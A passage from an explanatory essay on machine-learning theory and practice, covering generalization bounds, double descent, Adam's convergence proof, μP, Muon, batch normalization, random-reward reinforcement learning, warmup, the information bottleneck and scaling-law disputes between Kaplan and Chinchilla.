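| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network's design, the training procedure and the number of photographs were the same for the true labels and the random ones, so a bound on the error that depends only on these must be the same for both. To hold for the random labels, it must allow an error of about 90%, so it cannot explain why the error on the true labels was only 14%.

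Another popular explanation was regularization, meaning any method that discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. But the network in the table used no explicit regularization. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay and random cropping of the photographs, test accuracy on the true labels rose only to 89.05%.

The experiment does not rule out every bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a bound can also use properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, and that some of these bounds give meaningful guarantees for small networks that classify handwritten digits.

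Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 such properties. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network for each of the 2,187 combinations. With repeats, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They then checked how well each property ranked the networks by generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. The score, Kendall's τ, is 1 if a property ranks every pair of networks correctly and −1 if it ranks every pair in reverse.

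The VC dimension scored −0.25. Deeper networks have a higher VC dimension, but in this experiment they had smaller gaps. A well-known bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input scored −0.54, so it ranked about 77% of pairs incorrectly. The most successful measures were based on sharpness, or how easily small changes to the weights make a network fail on its training data. One of these scored 0.48, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly.

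Averages like these can hide serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures under many conditions and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one set of conditions. An engineer can instead test a network on held-out data, which usually takes little effort and is much more reliable.

### Double descent

Textbook advice on model size came from the bias-variance trade-off. A model that is too small misses real patterns, and one that is too large fits noise, so test error should fall and then rise as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that test error can fall again as the model grows further, a pattern they called double descent.

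In one experiment, researchers trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of adjustable weights. Error on new images was highest at about 10,000 weights, just enough for a model to fit every training image exactly. With many more weights, error fell below the lowest level reached with fewer than 10,000.

When a model is just large enough to fit the data, there is almost no more than one way to fit it, and the resulting curve may swing wildly between the data points. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. Belkin and colleagues showed this with curves through ten points. The weights of a model with 4,000 features had an overall size of about 159, compared with about 695 for a model with 40 features, and the larger model's curve was smoother.

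Double descent is the finding that test error can fall again as a model grows past the size needed to fit its training data perfectly. Engineers were already choosing networks that large when the finding became widely known, so it mostly justified what they did. Researchers disagree about whether theorists should have foreseen it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back to work by Opper three decades earlier and notes that it also occurs in linear models, but that work had not changed the standard advice.

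Double descent also matters less for the largest models than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common training practices suppress it. Language models also tend to be trained on far more tokens than they have weights. SmolLM3, for example, was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per weight, so it was far from the point where a model can fit all its training data exactly.

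### Adam's faulty proof

Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW descends, keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages recent slopes of the loss, and the other, v, averages their squares. The update is

w → w − η · m / √v

Dividing by √v gives every weight a step of similar size, whether its slopes are large or small. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam with a proof that, for a simple class of problems, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights.

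*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) found a mistake in Adam's convergence proof and gave a counterexample with a single weight x between −1 and 1. The loss repeats in a cycle of three steps, 3x on the first and −x on each of the next two. The losses in a cycle add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent reaches it because it moves three units left for every two units right. But Adam shrinks the large step. With the settings in the counterexample, it moves about 1.05 units left and then 0.76 and 0.97 units right, all multiplied by the learning rate, so it ends up at x = 1, the worst possible value.

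Reddi and colleagues proposed a repaired version, AMSGrad, in which v never decreases. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, then found an error in the proof for AMSGrad and supplied a new proof.

Practitioners kept using Adam. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) notes that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all chose settings to which the 2018 counterexample applies. The paper extends the result to every possible setting of Adam's two averages, and adds that Adam still seems more widely used than AMSGrad.

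Continuing to use Adam was not necessarily reckless. The counterexample shows that Adam fails on some sequence of losses, but an engineer can learn little from it about the losses that come up in training a language model. Heilman and Mohanty also cite work showing that, for a given problem, one can choose settings that make Adam converge. Engineers trusted Adam because it had worked on their own networks, so losing the proof gave them little reason to stop using it.

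### Keeping the learning rate fixed as networks grow

Theorists have been much more useful in working out how a network's settings should change with its width n, the number of units in a layer. Each unit in a hidden layer sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the sum is about √n times the size of one term. With 1,000 units and weights of about 1, the numbers would grow about 32-fold at each layer, or 10¹⁵-fold over ten layers if nothing else limited them. Starting with weights of about 1/√n prevents this. Yann LeCun and colleagues published that rule in 1998, and common software now applies something like it by default.

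The rule keeps the numbers under control at the start, but not during training. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, extends the reasoning to the updates:

1. Training does not change weights at random. It changes them in directions related to the inputs, so the effects of these changes add up instead of cancelling.
2. The total effect on a unit is therefore about n times the effect of one change, not √n times.
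3. If each weight changes by the same amount in a network twice as wide, the unit's output changes twice as much. A learning rate that suited the narrow network is now too high.
4. Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the slope. Dividing the learning rate for hidden weights by n therefore keeps the change in each unit's output about the same at any width.

Other layers need different rules.

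| Weights | Typical starting size | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first layer | Same at any width | Same at any width |
| Between hidden layers | Proportional to 1/√n | Proportional to 1/n |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |

A tiny network shows what goes wrong without them. Let its output be

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ) x

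with each u about 1 and each v about 1/√n. One step of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the network's error. This changes the output by θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x, or about θnx. The change is 100 times as large with 10,000 units as with 100. Under μP the learning rate for the v weights is proportional to 1/n, so the change is about θx at both widths.

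Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would also prevent the blow-up, but the first layer's updates do not grow with width, so that layer would then learn too slowly. In a language model, the first layer holds the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. μP avoids this slowdown, so it can improve a wide network as well as make it easier to tune.

Greg Yang of Microsoft and his colleagues tested the method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They shrank a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 from a width of 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights. They searched for good settings on the small network and copied them to the large one without further tuning. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large network. The large network reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for one trained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about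 as well across a set of tests as a published GPT-3 model twice its size.

Yang and colleagues reported two flaws in the comparison. They had accidentally given the 2.03 network a different method of tracking the positions of words. They had also trained the μP network with 32-bit numbers, because training kept failing with the 16-bit numbers they used for the other network. Either difference might explain some of the improvement. A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation was better controlled. With the same total amount of computation, settings copied under μP from a network a quarter as wide gave a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full network directly. Copying settings without μP made training fail.

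#### Where transfer fails

μP was never meant to cover everything. Yang and colleagues did not expect settings for regularization to transfer, because the right amount also depends on how much data there is. *Tensor Programs V* also left a puzzle. The small network must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large one's, yet a large network is only worth training if it will do better than the small one. Experiments showed that such widths exist, but nobody had derived why they should. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best learning rate settles down as width grows, but only for networks without nonlinear functions.

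Later users found more limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that transfer helped mainly early in training unless engineers also adjusted the weight decay. Physicists who used μP to tune networks for particle-collision calculations report in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) that it was useful but became unstable for their largest networks. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a modified transformer whose best learning rate did not transfer until researchers worked out new scaling rules for it. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether settings transfer between networks of different depths.

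These are repairs to a method that works, and the K2 team's experiments also support it. At a fixed depth, the number of weights N grows roughly as the square of the width n, so the team's 1/√N rule for the learning rate closely matches the 1/n rule that theorists had derived for hidden layers.

### Muon, a mixed case

Muon is an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like Adam, it averages recent slopes, but it treats all the weights between two layers as one table, or matrix. Any matrix M can be written as a combination of separate directions, with the strength of each recorded in Σ:

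M = UΣVᵀ

Usually a few strong directions dominate the update. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

This design had a mathematical idea behind it, and Simon and colleagues count Muon among the optimizers that theory has motivated. But they also list as an open question why Adam and Muon beat simpler methods. In *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still call Muon's behaviour "poorly understood from a theoretical perspective", and offer a partial explanation based on a simplified training procedure. Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample applies to Muon as well as Adam.

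Engineers used Muon before they had an explanation for why it worked. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how one team used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. The team first had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates. In 2025 the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 added another modification, MuonClip, to keep training stable.

Two papers from 2026 found limits to Muon's advantage over AdamW. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* finds that Muon is fast early in training but weaker later, and suggests switching to AdamW partway through. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* compares the two on between 2.4 billion and 38.4 billion tokens. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models struck a better balance between learning and forgetting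 after fine-tuning. These amounts of data are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest models. It does show that an engineer who chose Muon for its lower pretraining loss could end up with a worse model after fine-tuning.

### The score so far

| Case | Did theory come first? | Did practice change? | Did it hold at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | Yes | Yes | No, too costly |
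| Classical generalization bounds | Yes | Not for large networks | No |
| Double descent | Only in simple models | Little | Rarely seen in language models |
| Adam's convergence proof | It came with the method | No | The proof failed, the method did not |
| Initialization scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| μP | Yes | Yes, for some teams | Mostly, with repairs |
| Muon | Partly | Yes | Yes for initial training, less clear after fine-tuning |

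Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and someone else might choose different ones. Still, the two clearest successes for neural networks, initialization and μP, come from calculating the typical size of a quantity inside a network. The bounds and Adam's proof were attempts at worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over such guarantees, and these cases support that choice.

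Simon and colleagues expect such predictions to grow into a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. Skeptics object that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them take few resources and are easy to repeat, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Skeptics also object that theorists understand only very simple networks, which are nothing like a large language model. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one small part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. μP is good evidence for this, since engineers can use it to set a learning rate even though it doesn't explain what the network learns.

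Some of their other examples are weaker. They cite scaling laws, which researchers found by fitting curves to experiments, and Muon, whose success they cannot yet explain. They also consider the objection that AI will understand neural networks before people do. They think human experts working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, but give little evidence.

Their forecast is at least specific enough to check. They list ten open problems they expect a theory to solve within a decade, including what makes one optimizer better than another and whether engineers can stop tuning settings altogether. A training team could judge progress on tuning by counting the settings it still has to find by trial and error.

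## Why have techniques worked while their explanations were wrong?

A technique can work even when its inventors' explanation is false, because whether the explanation is correct has no effect on how the network trains. Machine learning researchers often propose an explanation alongside a technique that already works, and people then tend to count the technique's success as evidence for the explanation.

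### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network while it trains. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it at Google. For each unit, the method takes the value x that the unit produces on every example in a small batch, and computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values across the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other weights, so the network can undo the rescaling where that lowers the loss. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four examples. The rescaled values x̂ are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the earlier layers change so that the same examples produce 20, 40, 60 and 80, the rescaled values stay the same.

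With batch normalization, an image classifier matched its earlier accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that the technique helps by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. In their account, each layer learns from the outputs of the layer before it, whose weights are also changing, so it must keep adapting as the distribution of its inputs shifts. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) treats internal covariate shift as an established problem and offers another way to remove it.

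Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift in layer inputs. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise right after each normalization step. They changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step, so the next layer's inputs kept shifting and were less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training.

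Since the mean and variance may have been the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues tried a broader definition of the shift, based on how much the slope of the loss for one layer's weights changes when training updates the layers before it. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more internal covariate shift than networks without it.

#### A smoother loss surface

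Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. A surface is smooth in this sense if its slope changes slowly from one set of weights w₁ to another, w₂:

‖slope at w₁ − slope at w₂‖ ≤ K ‖w₁ − w₂‖

When K is small, the slope stays accurate over a longer step, so engineers can use a higher learning rate. Early in training, slopes in the normalized network changed nearly 100 times less along each step than in the unnormalized one. Santurkar and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, batch normalization makes slopes change less. Other ways of rescaling a layer smoothed the surface and sped up training about as much as batch normalization did, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in an unnormalized network.

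The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The noise experiment made inputs unstable while keeping batch normalization, and training was still fast. Santurkar and colleagues mostly showed that smoothness goes along with fast training. They did not run the matching test of making the surface rough again while keeping batch normalization. In 2019, Greg Yang and colleagues showed that batch normalization can also have the opposite effect. In very deep networks without shortcuts between layers, it makes the slopes at the start of training grow exponentially with depth, until the network cannot train. Smoothing may therefore explain the speed-up in the networks Santurkar and colleagues studied, but it is not a general property of batch normalization.

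### Random rewards

Developers often improve a language model's mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that match the answer key and 0 to the rest. A common procedure, GRPO, then gives each answer i a score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in four is correct, it scores about 1.73 and the other three score −0.58. The obvious explanation for any improvement is that the rewards tell the model which answers are right.

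In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with worse rewards in place of the correct ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
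| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

By this comparison, only about 8 of the 29 points depended on knowing which answers were right. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse. The result also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended. On those problems, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

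#### Code and clipping

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Without that training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening cut one Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards thus seemed to strengthen a habit that happened to help Qwen.

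But random rewards should push each habit down as often as up. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that typically gives no extra credit for raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round. A token with a probability of 0.10 reaches the limit at 0.12. One with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never holds it back. Over many rounds, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write. The researchers left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but presented clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

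Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen often improved with clipping switched off. They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of G answers are correct, random rewards take away, on average,

n(G − n) / G

of the credit that the correct answers should get. With 16 answers, that is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. However, the same formula gives all the credit that correct answers would get from a perfect checker, so on average none is left in either case. This may explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

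#### Memorized problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. A Llama model completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none.

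Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. The team concluded that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces this retrieval to particular layers of the network.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much higher before training without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one.

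Memorization does not seem to fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues got such gains with a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs, though they acknowledge signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of both the Llama base model and the stronger model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by using newly generated arithmetic questions. They applied random rewards to saved copies of an OLMo model from different points in its original training. One copy gained an average of 4.3 points, and a slightly later one gained 26.8 because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

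Both copies also learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, and the later copy still gained more, so the difference must lie partly in the model itself. But the effect varied widely across twelve later copies. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10. Mao and colleagues think that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has, but they acknowledge that the model may only learn a more reliable way of producing answers.

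*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviewed 58 studies and considered the mechanism still open. The studies it compares differ in prompts, clipping and models, so the explanations may each be right about different experiments. Correct rewards do teach the model something, since the OLMo copy that gained 4.3 points from random rewards gained 79.5 from correct ones. But a higher score on a familiar test does not show that the rewards taught the model anything.

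### Warmup and the information bottleneck

Learning-rate warmup, the practice of starting with tiny steps and lengthening them, has had several explanations. Engineers first thought it protected training while the weights were changing fastest. Later, some attributed the need for warmup to Adam's running averages, which are computed from very few gradients at the start. That cannot be the full explanation, because warmup also helps ordinary gradient descent, which keeps no such averages.

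*Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) explains it by sharpness, here meaning the curvature of the loss surface. In a simple valley with loss ½λw², one step of gradient descent gives

w → (1 − ηλ)w

If the sharpness λ is 100, a learning rate η of 0.01 takes w to the minimum in one step, but a rate of 0.03 turns w into −2w and the loss grows. On a real loss surface, a rate that is too high for the current sharpness can push the weights into a flatter region, where that rate is safe. Warmup makes this move gradual. The finding also complicates the claim that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss surface, because the surface's smoothness depends partly on the learning rate.

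The information bottleneck account was an attempt to explain why trained networks generalize. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2017 that training has two phases. In the first, a layer's output T gains information about both the input X and the correct label Y. In the second, T loses information about X. The mutual information I(X;T) measures how much information T carries about X, in bits. For example, a layer that tells eight equally likely inputs apart carries 3 bits about them, and one that only sorts them into two equal groups carries 1. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that this compression is why networks generalize well.

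*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews, claim by claim, the counterexamples that Andrew Saxe and colleagues found. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used units whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues switched to ReLU, a common function that has no upper limit, the compression disappeared. A network with no nonlinear function generalized well without compressing. The original kind of network still compressed when every training step used all the data, which contradicts the original theory's claim that the randomness of small batches drives compression.

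The reply, which *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes, was that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Mutual information is indeed hard to estimate in such networks, because the result depends on how finely researchers divide up the units' outputs. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists later studies that did find compression with ReLU. But *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the same ReLU network compressed from some random starting points and not from others. So compression does happen, but too irregularly to be the general reason that networks perform well on new data.

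### Why wrong explanations last

A technique's success is weak evidence for an explanation when rival explanations predict the same success. Stable inputs and a smoother loss surface would both make training faster, so batch normalization's 14-fold speed-up was not evidence for one explanation over the other. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". They complain that papers often present speculation as explanation, and that later papers repeat it as fact. Ioffe and Szegedy never said exactly how to measure internal covariate shift, yet a later paper called it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train. Lipton and Steinhardt also include examples from their own work, such as Steinhardt's untested claim that a large number of irrelevant features gives attackers more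 room.

Many papers also lack ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study which found that a series of published improvements in language modelling came from better tuning rather than new network designs. But an ordinary ablation would not have exposed the mistake about batch normalization, because both explanations predict that removing it slows training. Santurkar and colleagues had to keep the technique and disrupt the step by which it supposedly worked. Training with random rewards is a similar test for reinforcement learning, because it keeps the training procedure but removes the information about correct answers. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control.

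Few people have a reason to run such tests, since an engineer who adds batch normalization gets faster training whether or not the explanation for it is right. Reviewers may also prefer a new method to a careful study of an old one. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that researchers ask whether they trust an explanation enough to base a prediction on it or use it to fix a system.

### What wrong explanations cost, and when they help

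A wrong explanation can mislead people when they use it to choose what to do next. Shao and colleagues found that two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen often gave no improvement on other models. Researchers who had tested only Qwen could easily have mistaken an effect specific to Qwen for a general one. Such narrow testing is common. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

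The belief that this kind of training tolerates bad rewards can also do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real checkers do not make random errors of this kind. When the answer key consisted entirely of the model's own wrong answers, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 9 points. A team that stopped checking its answer key because of the first result could lose much of the benefit of training.

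Checking everything first can also delay important results. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that the network that transformed image recognition in 2012 combined several techniques without ablations, and that some later proved unnecessary. The experiments were so expensive, and the results so important, that waiting for ablations may not have been worthwhile.

A mistaken idea can also lead to a good invention. Ioffe and Szegedy developed batch normalization by trying to hold each layer's inputs steady. Dropout's inventors compared their method, which switches off random units during training, to sexual reproduction. They put the comparison in a section labelled "Motivation", so readers could use the method without taking the biology as evidence for why it works.

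## How well can results be predicted from scale without a theory?

Engineers can sometimes forecast the final loss of a very large training run to within 1% by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller runs. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, although it summarizes past measurements and there is no agreed explanation of its shape. The curve describes training, so an engineer can use it to estimate the loss but not how the finished network will answer a question.

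### Fitting a curve to the loss

The most widely used formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can guess every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of weights removes about a fifth of the second term. Researchers fit the five constants to finished runs.

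Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants that Hoffmann's team had published. They recovered data on 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team had used its findings to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and about 1.4 trillion training tokens. For that model the second term is 482.01/5,915, or about 0.082, and the third is 2085.43/27,737, or about 0.075. The predicted loss is therefore 1.974. The original constants give a different answer:

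| Weights | Tokens | Loss, refitted constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.531 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 1.806 |

The original and refitted formulas predict almost the same loss for the small model, but their predictions diverge as models grow. The gap of 0.05 at Chinchilla's size matters because, by the refitted formula, a team would need about ten times as much compute to lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.921.

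The original constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. They implied training on about 70 tokens per weight. Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the refitted constants also imply 20. Hoffmann's team had also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

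Better fitting removes only some of the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published collections of runs and searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure often stops well short of the best fit. But in an example with artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, after Breiman.

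### Forecasts made before the run

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

Marin, the open project that struggled with loss spikes, has since made its forecasts easier to check by registering them in advance. In 2026 it trained a series of models called Delphi with the same recipe and used the smaller ones to forecast the loss of the largest, which had 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the web page for one of the smaller models. Making the forecast took about 300 times less compute than training the largest model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang,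 2026) describes how the project also registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a later model with 129 billion weights. The final loss was lower, so the forecast was wrong even though the model did better than expected.

Hoffmann's formula does not deserve the credit for the impressive Delphi result. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the seven largest Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. Marin's own forecast had an average error of 0.018, while a standard fit of Hoffmann's formula had an error of 0.149. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, learned to correct the formula's errors on the smaller runs and had the lowest average error, 0.009. It was also the hardest method to interpret. These comparisons came after the runs had finished, so they are weaker evidence than a registered forecast.

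### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Researchers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between more weights and more tokens. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a given C, more weights means fewer tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of weights grows as C^0.73. Hoffmann's team put the exponent at about 0.5. Given 100 times as much compute, a team following Kaplan would use 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as many tokens, while a team following Hoffmann would use ten times as many of each.

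Developers followed Kaplan's advice for GPT-3 and several later models. Chinchilla then outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute, so the earlier models had been too big for their training data.

Two groups worked out in 2024 why the estimates had differed. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the method step by step. On one of their two data sets, the exponent fell as follows:

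| Method | Exponent | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.864 | 0.998 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.994 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.574 | 0.999 |
| Keep the rate constant, but tune settings for each model size | 0.518 | 0.998 |

They start from 0.864 because Kaplan's team had measured an exponent of 0.88 before adjusting it for batch size.

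Leaving out the last layer understates total compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest, because the layer accounts for a larger share of a small network's compute. Kaplan's team had also used the same long warmup for every model, so the small ones were still warming up when they should have been finishing. They needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which made the best model at low budgets appear smaller than it really was. As a result, the best size seemed to grow too quickly with compute.

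Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan's team leaving out the embeddings when it counted weights. Embeddings make up about half of a network with 20 million weights but only a few percent of one with a billion. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training runs, analyzed them with Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. When they trained five tiny networks, they got an exponent of 0.49 counting all the weights and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

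The two groups weigh the causes differently, but both found that Kaplan's method distorted the results for small models most. An error that shrinks smoothly as models grow can change the slope of a line without bending it. Kaplan's method therefore gave an exponent of 0.864 with a nearly perfect fit, and a researcher who looked only at the fit would have had no reason to doubt the exponent. Nobody knew that the line depended on the length of the warmup until someone changed the warmup.

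Hoffmann's team had guessed that the disagreement came from Kaplan's learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the schedule moved the exponent only from 0.603 to 0.574, and that they could reach nearly 0.5 with a constant learning rate. Hoffmann's advice has held up better than his team's explanation of Kaplan's error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results hold under three ways of counting Chinchilla's weights, although *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in one of the team's fitting methods.

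Tuning may be the biggest trap for anyone working with small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4 million to 34 million weights and tried to forecast the loss of larger ones. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small networks are harder to tune, since only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Unlike Pearce and Song, they found that how weights were counted made little difference. But they were judging the curve by how well it forecast the loss, and a curve can forecast loss reasonably well and still be a poor guide to dividing a budget.

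### From loss to abilities

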